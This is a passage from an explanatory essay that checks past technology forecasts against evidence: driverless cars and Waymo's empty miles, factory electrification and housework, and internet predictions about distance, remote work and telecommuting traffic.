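| Drove under 127 miles a week before | +137% | +110% |

Families with children already had full schedules, and the chauffeur could take over some of their driving. Elderly people were in the car for most of their extra travel. One household included a person who could not drive because of a disability and had relied on public transport. With a chauffeur, that person's commute took half as long and the household's vehicle miles rose by 700 per cent, so fewer miles would not have been an improvement for them.

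The Sacramento households got the driver for free but still paid for fuel, parking and tolls. Other features of the study may have exaggerated the result. About a third of participants said they had moved some activities into the chauffeur week, although total travel did not differ significantly between the weeks before and after. Excluding trips that started or ended outside the region reduces the increase from 60 to 44 per cent. The participants were also unusual. Of the 862 households invited, 50 signed up. Among the people who took part, 88 per cent had a bachelor's degree, compared with 29 per cent in the region, and two-thirds said they couldn't wait for driverless cars.

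Other limits of the experiment held travel down. Participants had to book their 60 hours with the chauffeur in advance, and 70 per cent thought they would have used a real driverless car more. One cancelled a late-night trip because she wanted the chauffeur early the next morning. The trial was also too short, at one or two weeks, for anyone to move to a more distant suburb because of it. Of the nine households that had a chauffeur for two weeks, six travelled less in the second week, but Harb and colleagues attribute most of the difference to single outings such as a trip to San Francisco.

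The experiment's most important limit for a traffic forecast is that 43 households are too few to slow Sacramento's roads, so it measured how much people would travel at today's speeds. If everyone had such a car, congestion would probably discourage some travel and keep the increase below 60 per cent. But vehicle miles would fall only if delays cancelled the whole increase. The roads would then be at least as slow as before, so Nesnow's entry on punctuality would be wrong instead.

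### What Waymo's empty miles can and cannot tell us

Robotaxis now provide evidence from ordinary use. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, began full commercial service in San Francisco in August 2023, and California requires it to report its mileage. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analysed 86 million miles and about 14 million trips up to December 2025. A passenger was aboard for 53.6 per cent of the distance. The cars drove the rest empty, on the way to a pickup or while repositioning or waiting for a request.

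The share of miles with a passenger started at 36 per cent and levelled off at 55 to 57 per cent from mid-2025. Larger fleets and more customers helped cut the empty distance per trip from about 5.1 to 2.8 miles. But Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that the share of miles with no rider aboard rose from 41.1 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47.9 per cent of 33.3 million miles in the third. Total mileage rose by 18 per cent while rides fell by 3 per cent. Hubbard suggests that the fleet had grown faster than demand, that cars were preparing for new service areas, or that Waymo was still recovering from a pause in freeway service. If any of these is right, some of the increase in empty miles may be temporary.

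It is tempting to conclude that Waymo nearly doubles traffic, but that depends on what its passengers would otherwise have done. The average ride in that quarter carried its passenger 4.25 miles and, counting empty driving, put about 8.2 miles on the road. Human ride-hailing drivers also travel empty, for more than 40 per cent of their miles by an estimate that Abdelhalim cites. Taking 40 per cent, the net effect of one robotaxi ride would be roughly as follows:

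| What the ride replaces | Miles it removes | Net change |
|---|---|---|
| A lift from a friend who then drives home | 8.5 | −0.3 |
| A ride with a human ride-hailing driver | 7.1 | +1.1 |
| A trip in the passenger's own car | 4.25 | +3.9 |
| A bus journey, a walk or no trip at all | 0 | +8.2 |

The own-car row doesn't include any circling for a parking space, and counting it would reduce the difference. The result also depends on which quarter's figures are used. With the previous quarter's, replacing a human ride-hailing driver would have added only about a tenth of a mile. A company whose passengers mostly switched from Uber would therefore have added little traffic in the spring, even though two-fifths of its miles were empty.

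To fill in the table, researchers would need to know how many rides belong in each row. They could ask passengers what they would have done without the robotaxi, but the answers are not very reliable. A better test would give discounts to a random group of residents and compare all their travel, including walking and trips in their own cars, with that of a group without discounts. It would have to run long enough to see whether anyone sells a car. Even if robotaxi passengers freed some road space, Duranton and Turner's results suggest that other drivers would take up part of it.

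The dispute over empty miles has sharpened in New York, where Waymo wants to operate. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, written with researchers at Hunter College, concludes that replacing a ride-hailing vehicle with a robotaxi would increase mileage and congestion there. It argues that scarce parking would leave Waymo's cars driving around between passengers. Fleisher (2026), Waymo's policy development and research manager, replied in *Waymo Speaks* that New York is much denser than California, so a car would not have to go far to find its next passenger. She adds that Waymo pays for every empty mile, whereas ride-hailing platforms pass that cost on to their drivers.

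Both points are sound but incomplete. Waymo pays for its own energy, wear and risk, but almost nothing for the delay its empty cars cause other people. It also has a reason to keep spare cars moving if that shortens waiting times and wins customers. In California, the incentive to cut empty miles has so far not been enough to keep their share falling.

Fleisher proposes letting robotaxis wait at the kerb. Researchers from two University of California campuses modelled this and found that it would cut empty miles by more than 60 per cent. A 60 per cent cut in California would have lowered the empty share of miles in the third quarter from 47.9 per cent to about 27 per cent, well below the figure for human ride-hailing. The estimate comes from a model that Waymo requested, but a city could test it cheaply by issuing permits on a few streets. Whether robotaxis add to New York's traffic may therefore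 depend more on how the city allocates kerb space than on the cars themselves.

### Safer roads

Nesnow's prediction of fewer deaths and injuries holds up better. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, even though its cars drove more miles. According to Hubbard, the rate of 6.0 per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters of comparable data. Collisions per ride also fell, by about 29 per cent, so extra empty miles don't explain the improvement.

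These figures count any contact, however minor, so they cannot be compared directly with police records of human crashes, which miss many small bumps. They are also a poor guide to deaths. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, and with the 35,000 annual deaths that Evans cited, that is about one death for every 90 million miles, so average human drivers would probably have killed nobody in Waymo's 33.3 million miles either. Open Plans calls the company's preliminary record encouraging but wants more miles in more conditions. It also argues that the right comparison is with professional for-hire drivers, who are safer than ordinary ones. That is true for passengers who would otherwise have taken a taxi, but the gain is much larger for those who would have driven home drunk.

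More travel will cancel some of the safety benefit. If driverless cars have 80 per cent fewer serious crashes per mile and vehicle miles rise by 60 per cent, as in Sacramento, serious crashes fall to 0.2 × 1.6, or 32 per cent of their old number. Mileage would have to reach five times its old level to cancel the whole benefit. Driverless cars also have no driver to respond to better safety by going faster, although pedestrians and other motorists might take more risks around a car they expect to stop. A first-order forecast works well here because the direct effect is large compared with any likely reaction.

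### Drivers and owners

A list that predicts the end of driving jobs assumes that each robotaxi replaces a fixed number of drivers. Li and Zardini review models in which human drivers decide whether to work for a platform by comparing their expected earnings with what they could get elsewhere. In some of these models, the platform gives rides to its driverless cars first. Human drivers then wait longer between passengers and earn less per hour, so some of them leave. That leaves more rides for the drivers who stay, and their earnings recover.

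If drivers can easily find other work, robotaxis will mostly reduce the number of drivers rather than their hourly pay. Steady average earnings would then be weak evidence that robotaxis had done drivers no harm. Drivers without good alternatives would stay and earn less. To distinguish these outcomes, researchers need data on the number of drivers, their hours, including unpaid waiting, and their earnings after the cost of the car. Some driving jobs could also survive because a fleet large enough for Friday evening would stand idle on Tuesday morning, so a platform may prefer to own fewer robotaxis and pay people to drive at busy times.

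Private car ownership could also rise or fall. Nesnow expects technology companies to turn transport into a pay-as-you-go service, which could reduce the miles people travel, as he predicts. Someone who owns a car has already paid for it and mostly considers fuel when deciding whether to make a trip, but a taxi fare has to cover the car as well. In the illustration above, where time in a driverless car is valued at $0.25 a mile, people would travel less than before if the fare exceeded $0.85 a mile.

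Alternatively, people could buy driverless cars and rent them out. Tesla has said it aims to let customers add their own cars to its robotaxi network. In Li and Zardini's model, passengers wait less when more owners offer their cars, so fewer people need a car of their own. But rental income also makes a car cheaper to own, and some people may buy one only to rent it out. Owners have to weigh that income against the chance that the car will be carrying a passenger when they want it. In simulations based on American travel and cost data, sharing raised or lowered ownership, depending on the density of the market, the price of the cars and how the platform operated.

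### Charging for the road

Governments can also react, most directly by charging for driving. Duranton and Turner conclude that congestion pricing is the main remaining tool against traffic jams, since neither new roads nor more public transport relieved them. Cervero, who disagreed with studies like theirs about the effect of new roads, also favoured better pricing, along with land-use planning. A charge discourages the extra trips that would otherwise fill a new lane. Charging matters more for driverless cars because their passengers mind delays less.

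In the illustration, halving the cost of time saved the traveller $0.25 a mile, so a charge of roughly $0.25 a mile would return the total to $1.10 and vehicle miles to their original level. The commuter who sends an empty car home would pay $17 a day instead of $12, and more commuters would pay for parking instead. To discourage those trips in particular, a city could charge more for empty miles, as several researchers recommended to Jalopnik.

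A flat charge would also fall on the people who gained most from the chauffeurs. Harb and colleagues suggest allowances for elderly, disabled and low-income travellers, and rules that discourage or limit empty trips. They want governments to introduce these measures before driverless cars become common. After one week, some participants in the pilot begged Harb to let them keep the chauffeur, and he expects that taking away free empty trips will be much harder once people have built their routines around them.

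## Why did electrification not do what its forecasters expected?

Driverless cars are still too rare to check most forecasts about them. Electrification is a better test because rich countries completed it long ago and its forecasters published many of their predictions. In 1880 electricity ran telegraphs and a few harsh street lamps, and by 1929 it drove most of the machinery in American factories.

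Some of the earliest predictions came from fiction. *Electrical futures past* (Gooday, 2005) describes *The Diothas*, an 1883 novel by the scientist John Macnie, in which machines have made servants unnecessary and people work three hours a day. Edward Bellamy's far more popular *Looking Backward* (1888) imagined a similar world in the year 2000. Engineers with electrical projects to sell soon wrote in the same style. One of them, James Gordon, predicted in 1892 that "most manual labour will become unnecessary".

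By the 1920s forecasters were also predicting where people would live. *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came*, by the historian Thomas Hughes in Invention & Technology, recounts a 1925 message from Gifford Pinchot, governor of Pennsylvania, to the General Assembly. Pinchot wanted a system called Giant Power, with huge power stations at the western coal mines and high-voltage lines to the eastern cities, supplying small towns and farms on the way. He blamed steam for crowding industry into cities and emptying the countryside, and expected electricity to reverse both.

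### Electric light

In October 1878 Thomas Edison announced an electric lamp with light soft enough for the home, and gas shares tumbled. Two years later he admitted in print that he had not delivered it. Homes and offices could buy his light from 1882, but few did because it cost far more than gas. That year his British competitor St George Lane-Fox promised that a public electricity supply would light homes at "probably" a twelfth of the cost of gas.

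The investors who sold their gas shares were right that electric light would replace gas, though they were decades early. They had assumed that Edison would soon solve his technical problems and that gas lighting would not improve. But Gooday notes that the Welsbach mantle, a sleeve that glows brightly in a gas flame, came on sale in the 1890s and helped keep gas competitive until most households had electricity. When electric light did spread, it did more than replace gas lamps. Builders used it to light the interiors of tall buildings, and cities used it to light their streets.

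### Four ways to drive a factory

In a typical factory of 1880, one steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that the whole network turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

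Manufacturers first used electricity to replace the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the steam engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms. The power came by wire from a dam upriver, but the shafts, belts and rows of machines stayed where they were. A shoe factory in Maine still worked this way in 1962.

The next arrangement was *group drive*, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. In the early 1890s, General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. Managers could stop one department without stopping the others, and could run each department's shaft in any direction. The Keating Wheel Company, a bicycle maker in Connecticut, used this freedom in 1897 to build a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building.

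*Unit drive* put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts altogether. Factories could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, so workers spent less time carrying things. With no belts overhead, cranes could reach any part of the floor and skylights could light it. The US Government Printing Office found room for 40 more presses in the same building. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) adds that firms could build single-storey plants with a continuous flow of materials, and could make them lighter because the structure no longer had to carry the shafts.

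### What the motor was worth by itself

A first-order forecast would estimate the coal saved by replacing the engine in an otherwise unchanged factory. Group drive typically saved 20 to 25 per cent of the coal, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so the saving came to less than 1 per cent of those costs. Devine estimates that everything a manufacturer spent on driving machinery, including equipment and maintenance, came to about 5 per cent of production costs, so even free power would have made goods only about that much cheaper to produce.

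Manufacturers reported much larger gains. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised their experience as 20 or 30 per cent more output, and sometimes more, from the same floor space, machinery and workers. If output rises by 25 per cent and only spending on materials increases, all other costs per unit fall by 20 per cent. The reports came from early adopters describing their own success to fellow engineers, so the average factory probably gained less. But the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works thought the power saving mattered so little that he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power.

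Most of the gain came from firms' reaction to the motor, which allowed them to rearrange their factories. People who worked with the machines foresaw this but misjudged how soon it would happen. At an engineers' meeting in 1895, one speaker expected small electric cranes to transform the handling of materials. By 1904 most observers thought unit drive would eventually take over for nearly all large tools, and one engineer was "perfectly confident" that even very small machines would soon have their own motors.

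### Why the gains waited until the 1920s

The productivity figures in Devine come from the economist John Kendrick. Set to 100 in 1899, they show how little of the gain arrived with the first motors:

| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour of labour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
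| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

The electric share rose by 20 to 30 percentage points in each decade, but productivity jumped only in the third. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first two would have concluded that electricity did little for labour productivity and lowered capital productivity.

The delay was partly due to *complementary investment*, meaning the redesign, training and equipment that a technology needs before it yields its main benefits. A plant often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity with unit drive as with group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, whereas machines sharing a motor rarely all needed full power at once. The cost rose much less, because the plant no longer needed shafts. A 1923 study of Japanese spinning mills, cited by David and Wright, found that unit drive cost 10 to 27 per cent more to install. Toolmakers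 also had to redesign machines they had built for belts. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as only a trend.

The biggest obstacle was that firms already had working factories. Suppose an old belt-driven plant makes a tonne of goods for $80 in wages, fuel and upkeep. A new electric plant does it for $65, plus $25 to pay for the building and equipment. The owner of the old plant keeps it, since $80 is less than $90. A firm starting from scratch would choose electricity, because a new belt-driven plant might cost $80 to run and $20 to build, or $100 in total. The technology therefore spreads only as fast as old plants wear out and new ones are built. David and Wright consider this the main reason adoption was slow before the 1920s, when a good climate for investment led firms to build new plants.

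Cheap electricity from power companies also came late. Factories bought the power for 36 per cent of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57 per cent in 1919. Small firms that could not afford a generator could now use motors. Some power companies also helped factories reorganise. From 1905 Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and had its engineers install them free of charge.

Much of the 1920s surge in productivity had little to do with electricity. In the decade before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States. The war and then new laws stopped this migration. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher relative to prices than they had been ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright argue that these changes and electrification reinforced each other. For example,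 an electrified plant was easy to disrupt, which made reliable long-term workers more valuable. Forecasters in 1900 could not have predicted the immigration laws of the 1920s by studying electric motors.

Management was also changing. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* cites the historian Alfred Chandler's work on the rise of large firms run by salaried managers. In the early 1920s, Ford bought into mining, shipping and rail freight to control the flow of materials, and within five years it cut the time between mining ore and finishing a car from 14 days to 3.4.

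### How much was due to electricity?

Economists call electricity a *general purpose technology*, one that many industries can use and that leads to further inventions in each of them. If it caused the surge, productivity should have accelerated in most industries at once, and David and Wright found faster growth in 13 of 14 American industry groups in the 1920s. Productivity should also have accelerated in other countries as they electrified, and they found that it did in Britain and Japan. In British manufacturing, growth in *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to labour and capital together, rose from 0.6 per cent a year before the First World War to 1.9 per cent between 1924 and 1937. In Japan it rose from 2.2 per cent a year to 4.3 in the 1920s and then fell back to 2.2. American growth changed more abruptly, rising from 0.2 per cent to 5.3 and then falling to just under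 2.

Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, added Germany and France and found a less regular pattern. The four follower countries adopted electricity along similar paths, but their output per worker responded differently. In France it grew quickly in the 1920s and stagnated in the 1930s. In Germany it grew somewhat faster than before the war, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also dispute David and Wright's claim that British factories had caught up with American ones by the end of the 1930s. For most of the period, electricity use per worker was about three times as high in America as in Europe. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure, since a country can run nearly all its machines on electricity and still use little power per worker.

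Their most direct test compared 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. Growth in electricity use per worker was only weakly correlated with growth in output per worker (0.22). This is strong evidence against predicting productivity from electricity use, at least over five years. It is weaker evidence against Devine's explanation, because a firm that added motors without rearranging its factory would use more electricity but gain little productivity.

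Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, raise a different objection. They recalculated American productivity with better data on workers' education, which left less growth to attribute to technology. They estimate that total factor productivity in the private economy grew by 1.3 per cent a year between 1899 and 1941, compared with Kendrick's estimate of 1.7. They reject the claim that indirect benefits from electricity drove this growth, though they warn that there is no agreed way to measure such benefits. They credit an American system that made it easy for new firms and methods to displace old ones. Their explanation is closer to David and Wright's than it looks, because a country that lets old plants close gets redesigned ones sooner. The electric motor made the new factory possible, but how much of the 1920s productivity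 surge it explains remains uncertain.

### Why industry stayed in the cities

Pinchot was one of many who thought electricity would scatter industry. The writer Lewis Mumford made the clearest argument for this in the early 1930s. He argued that machines with their own motors no longer had to cluster around a belt drive, so people could make parts in small plants far from the city, possibly even on farms. He was right that firms could place machines more freely, but this also let them put more machines under one roof. Devine reports that detailed descriptions of very large factories began to appear as electric drive spread.

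Henry Ford did try smaller factories. By 1924 he had opened water-powered workshops in villages near Detroit, where 17 men made screws and carburettor parts at one old mill and 350 made valves at another plant. He let workers off for planting and harvest, and predicted that no factory would need more than a thousand men. Hughes thinks the workshops would probably have shown a loss if Ford had counted all the costs. The parts went to Ford's enormous plants at Highland Park and River Rouge for assembly.

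Hughes argues that the forecasters were wrong because they expected society to conform to the technology, when they should have asked how society would shape it, and because they underestimated the people who already ran the cities and factories. Those people used electricity to strengthen what they had. Lifts and electric light made tall buildings practical, and electric trains and subways brought in more workers to fill them. Private power companies earned relatively little from farms, so they put off wiring the countryside for years.

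A simpler reason may also be that driving the machinery was a small part of a manufacturer's costs. If it was only a twentieth, cheap power in a village was a weak reason to leave a city's workers, suppliers and customers. Some factories probably did move outwards because single-storey plants need more land for the same floor space, but they could find that land at the edge of a city.

Pinchot had warned that the benefits depended on laws to stop a private monopoly from controlling the power grid, and opponents blocked Giant Power, so he could have replied that nobody tested his forecast. But power lines eventually reached the countryside anyway, and villages of farmers who also made factory goods remained rare.

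His idea worked better in Japan, which already had many small workshops. Most of them could not afford steam engines but could afford small electric motors. David and Wright report that electrification brought small Japanese weaving factories about the same rate of return as large ones. Small match factories also survived competition from two large companies by buying German machines that ran on small motors. Cheap motors helped existing small producers stay in business, but did not create them in Pennsylvania.

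### Did appliances reduce housework?

Pinchot promised housewives the comforts of electric lighting, cooking and appliances, and Macnie had expected machines to replace servants. The first-order forecast is that a household with a washing machine spends less time on laundry. But the sociologist Joann Vanek reported in 1974 that full-time housewives still spent about as long on housework as they had in the 1920s. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that two reactions used up the time saved. Families began to expect cleaner clothes and homes, so they washed more often. The remaining work also fell more heavily on the housewife, because servants, husbands and children stopped doing their share.

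The field study of efficient washing machines described earlier found that people did hardly any more washing. This doesn't contradict Cowan, because those machines made each load cheaper for people who already had a washer, whereas the first electric machines saved hours of scrubbing and so gave people a much stronger reason to wash more.

Later estimates by the economist Valerie Ramey partly support the original forecast. According to NBER's *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century* (2008), women aged 18 to 64 did 18 fewer hours of housework a week in 2005 than in 1900, while men did about 13 more. Assuming equal numbers of women and men, the average adult did only about two and a half hours less a week. Ramey's broad definition of housework includes shopping and looking after relatives.

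Vanek's and Ramey's results are compatible because Vanek studied full-time housewives and Ramey studied all women. Many more women had paid jobs by 2005, which left them less time for housework. Appliances may have made it easier to take those jobs, but these totals can't show how much. Comparing homes that got electricity early with similar homes that got it late would measure that effect better.

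### Which forecasts were right?

Gordon's prediction of an end to manual labour does not fit the figures that show the factory surge. Output per hour in American manufacturing rose 2.2-fold between 1899 and 1929. If people had bought the same quantity of goods, factories would have needed 55 per cent fewer hours of work. But output rose 3.6-fold, so hours rose by 65 per cent, much as weaving jobs had grown in the previous century. A larger and richer population accounts for some of the extra demand. Hours did fall in the 1920s, when productivity rose fastest, but only by 5 per cent.

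Forecasts of devices did better. In 1890 Edison's senior electrician, Arthur Kennelly, wrote about electric burglar alarms, carpet sweepers and temperature control in the home. In 1892 the physicist William Crookes suggested that wireless telegraphy was close. This record looks better than it was because hits are easier to remember than misses. Crookes also hoped that electricity would make it rain only at night. Park Benjamin correctly predicted telephones without wires, but also expected doctors to diagnose patients from tastes and smells sent by telegraph.

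| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Homes will have many electrical devices | Right |
| Electric light will replace gas | Right, but much later than Edison promised |
| Even small machines will soon have their own motors | Right, but not common until the 1920s |
| Housework will shrink | Right for women, but barely true for adults as a whole |
| Most manual labour will become unnecessary | Wrong direction up to 1929, as factory hours rose |
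| Industry will leave the crowded cities | Mostly wrong, as electricity also helped cities grow |

The predictions that came true later than expected were delayed mainly because the technology needed cheaper power, better equipment or new buildings. A forecaster could have allowed for these delays by asking how long factories last and what a new one costs. Forecasting the effects on labour and cities required knowledge of people's behaviour, such as how many more goods they would buy as prices fell and why firms had settled in cities. Macnie's prediction of a three-hour working day can't be judged yet because his novel is set in the 96th century.

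## Which forecasts about the internet came true, which failed, and why?

Forecasters in the 1990s often compared the internet with electricity. In 1995 a survey in The Economist predicted that the "death of distance" would probably be the most important economic force shaping society in the first half of the next century, and that its effects would be as pervasive as those of electricity. The Cypherpunks mailing list's *HUL_loo* (1995) reproduces the passage, which adds that cheap communication would change where people live and work. Some forecasters expected telecommunications to take commuters off the roads, and others expected buyers to deal directly with sellers. Two forecasters expected computers to need half of America's electricity. Enough time has passed to check all four forecasts.

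### The death of distance

Frances Cairncross, a journalist at The Economist, used the phrase "the death of distance" as the title of a book. In *Byte ride to everywhere*, an article in the Independent, she based her forecast on the falling price of phone calls. A three-minute call from London to New York cost £3.30 in 1986 and just under 63p about a decade later, and carrying it cost the phone company less than an American cent a minute. She concluded that distance would eventually stop affecting the price of communication, and that work done with a keyboard and screen could be located anywhere in the world. A firm in Barbados was already processing claims for American insurers.

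She was right about prices, and so were others. Elon University's archive of early internet predictions includes two from 1995. The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling forecast that long-distance calls would have flat rates and that the surviving phone companies would be mobile ones. Nicholas Negroponte of MIT wrote in a column that charging by the minute, mile or bit was "about to fall apart". Many people now pay a monthly fee, and a video call to another continent costs them no more than one to the next street. These forecasts needed only that costs keep falling and that companies compete for customers. People reacted to lower prices by using the network more, which gave companies a reason to add capacity and so helped the forecasts come true.

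Cairncross also predicted that cheap information would help poor countries close their information gap with rich ones. Some people similarly argued that the internet would help isolated parts of the United States catch up by connecting them to suppliers and customers. *The Internet and Local Wages* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2012) found that business use of advanced internet technology was associated with substantial wage growth only in the 6 per cent of American counties that were already rich, populous and well educated, and had many firms in industries that relied on computers.

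The working-paper version, Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2009), used data from nearly 87,000 workplaces with more than 100 employees. A workplace counted as an advanced user if it ran at least two applications such as online purchasing or technical support. In the 163 favoured counties, wages grew by an average of 28.6 per cent between 1995 and 2000, and advanced internet use accounted for an estimated 6.5 percentage points of this. In the other 2,580 counties, wages grew by 20.5 per cent, and the internet accounted for an estimated 0.2 points. Email and web browsing had no clear connection with wages, perhaps because nearly every firm had them.

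According to Forman and his co-authors, the pattern arose because firms had to hire skilled staff and adapt their existing computer systems to use the technology, and prosperous cities had more of both. Cheap communication may also have strengthened good locations by letting firms there serve distant customers. Cairncross expected many companies to treat the whole world as their market, but such a company can still stay where it finds the best staff.

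The timing supports a causal explanation, since the connection between internet use and faster wage growth in these counties appeared only in 1996, after businesses began to invest. But the study covers five boom years, too few to tell whether poorer counties caught up later. Worldwide, Crafts (2005) found in *The ‘Death of Distance’* that international trade in services had grown, as Cairncross had predicted, but concluded that location still had an important effect on income.

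### Remote work since 2020

By 2019 most American households could have supported someone working from home. Polzin, Batur and Pendyala (2026) report in *Emerging Travel Behavior Insights From National Surveys and Count Data* that 86 per cent had broadband that year, but only 5.7 per cent of workers usually worked at home. The pandemic raised that share to 17.9 per cent in 2021, and it was still 13.3 per cent in 2024. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report in *SWAA September 2026 Updates* that people worked from home on about 26 per cent of paid days in July 2026, a figure that includes occasional days at home. They estimate that the pandemic permanently increased working from home by the equivalent of almost 40 years of earlier growth.

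Remote work is a better test of whether distance still decides where people live, and the forecast does only moderately well. Among full-time employees, Barrero and colleagues count 12 per cent who work entirely at home and 26 per cent who split the week between home and workplace. Someone who goes in twice a week can accept a longer commute but can't live on the other side of the country. Ramani and Bloom (2021), in *The Donut Effect of Covid-19 on Cities*, found that most households leaving city centres moved to the suburbs of the same city. Bloom later told SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, that this shift had lasted but was no longer growing.

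*Work from Home and Migration* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that fully remote workers were 40 to 50 per cent more likely than similar commuters to move between metropolitan areas, and tended to choose cheaper ones. People who like moving might also seek out remote jobs, so the researchers looked at workers whose employers had changed their rules on remote work, and found that easier access to remote work led to more moves. The paper attributes about half of the rise in migration between metropolitan areas since 2019 to remote work.

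Even so, in their long-run model, the largest cities lose only 0.8 per cent of their population. As people leave, rents fall in expensive cities and rise in cheap ones, so people have less reason to move. Remote workers who move also risk having to accept local wages if they lose their jobs. Cheap communication has therefore changed where many people live within a metropolitan area, but has done little to shrink the largest ones.

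### Telecommuting and traffic

Jack Nilles, a former NASA engineer, coined the word "telecommuting" and began testing the idea in 1973 at a large insurance company. He wanted companies to open satellite offices so that clerical workers could report to the one nearest their homes (Government Executive, *The Invention of Telecommuting*, 2015). In *Telecommuting*, Nilles, Carlson and colleagues (1976) hoped to relieve the "massive twice-daily peak commuting loads" of American cities. In their original report, they also predicted that people would have more time for family and friends and could walk or cycle to work.

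In *The Original Report*, Nilles recalls that productivity held up and the telecommuting trial succeeded, but that the company's president considered the idea too radical and dropped it. Thirty years later the same company was offering telecommuting again. Nilles concluded that organisational culture limited telecommuting more than technology did, and the low share of home workers in 2019 suggests he was right.

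His case for less traffic depended on what people would do with the time and road space they gained. In *Now That Travel Can Be Virtual, Will Congestion Virtually Disappear?*, Mokhtarian (1997) traces the hope of replacing travel to London newspapers of the late 1870s, soon after the invention of the telephone, but a century of better communication had not emptied the roads. In *Wenn die Telekommunikation den Verkehr so gut ersetzen kann* (2020), a translation of her 2009 article, she gives twelve reasons why. Some concern the limits of substitution, since activities such as haircuts must happen in person and many people enjoy going out. Others are reactions that add travel, such as spending the saved time and money on other trips or living farther from work.

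Mokhtarian notes that phone calls per American rose by 20 per cent between 1984 and 2004, while the distance covered by the average driver rose by 34 per cent between 1983 and 2001. Calls therefore did not simply replace travel, but rising incomes could explain both increases.

Studies disagree about whether working from home reduces travel. SSTI's *Workers offset their commute travel when working from home* (2024) describes research in which people made about one extra trip on days at home, but it was usually shorter than the commute, so they still travelled less in total. *Telecommuting most likely increases travel* (Link, 2024) summarises a review in which studies that tried to establish causes tended to find more travel overall, partly because some remote workers move. Both findings can be right, since someone who moves to a distant suburb may travel less on each day at home but cover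 more miles over the week.

The findings of MIT's *The Impact of Remote Work on how People Travel in the US* are much more favourable to Nilles. A 1 per cent fall in the number of people working on site went with a fall of about 1 per cent in vehicle miles and 2.3 per cent in public transport use. But Polzin and colleagues estimate that commuting made up only about 20 per cent of vehicle miles before the pandemic, so removing 1 per cent of commutes should directly remove about 0.2 per cent of miles, a fifth of the fall estimated in the MIT study. According to InTransition's *Remote Work v. Emissions v. Transit Ridership*, the data run from April 2020 to October 2022, when people were also avoiding shops, restaurants and visits, and the method may not have fully separated those changes from remote work.

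A first-order calculation gives a smaller saving. Home working rose from about 7 per cent of paid days before the pandemic to 26 per cent, so the number of commuting days fell by about a fifth. If the people who stopped commuting had commutes of average length, vehicle miles would fall by about 4 per cent. If each of them also made an extra trip a third as long as the daily commute, the saving would shrink to 2.7 per cent. A few years of ordinary traffic growth could hide a real saving of that size.

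*When Commuters Become Teleworkers* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reports fewer cars on the road at rush hour, though in many communities other traffic stayed the same or grew between 2019 and 2024. In California, the state transport department, Caltrans (2026), finds that driving has recovered more strongly in suburbs and family areas than in downtowns, which remain quiet. The average American commute shortened from 27.6 minutes in 2019 to 25.6 in 2021 but was back to 27.2 by 2024. Some of that rebound may be induced demand, and some may be people with long commutes returning to the office.

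The number of trips people make also depends on how they divide the workday between home and a workplace. Mokhtarian (2025) found in *Teleworking in the US* that people who worked entirely at home on a given day made the fewest trips. But nearly a third of people who did any work at home that day also went to a workplace. Those who split their hours between the two made the most trips.

Nilles's forecast of lighter peaks has therefore partly come true, about 45 years later and after a pandemic he could not have foreseen. Public transport lost a larger share of its users than the roads did. Its ridership in urban areas fell by about 20 per cent on average between 2019 and 2024. GAO warns that some transit agencies may have to limit access. If they cut services, some of their remaining passengers will probably drive.

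Some earlier forecasters had allowed for these reactions. The Public Interest Transportation Forum cited a 1993 government projection that telecommuting would cut vehicle miles by only 0.7 to 1.4 per cent over ten years. It expected other cars to fill part of the freed road space, and general growth in travel to outweigh the saving. Another report, on bettertransport.info, pointed out that travel and telecommunications had grown together for decades and that new demand appeared whenever a road opened. Like Evans on driverless cars, these forecasters did well because they started from what drivers had done before.

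### Buyers, sellers and middlemen

In *The Road Ahead* (1995), Bill Gates predicted that the new network would "eliminate distance" (the passage is in Elon University's archive). He also thought it would become the universal middleman, often leaving only the buyer and the seller involved in a sale. Like Gates, many other writers reasoned that free information would replace middlemen who earned a living by knowing who had what to sell, so they expected shops, agents and brokers to disappear.

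Finding a seller did become much easier, and travellers now book flights that an agent would once have booked for them. But when anyone can sell to anyone, buyers face more offers than they can read, from people they have no reason to trust. Cairncross foresaw part of this problem when she predicted that people would need search engines to find anything in the "endless dross" online, and that companies would compete for attention with personalised advertising. Both predictions came true, and search engines that sell advertising are themselves middlemen between buyers and sellers.

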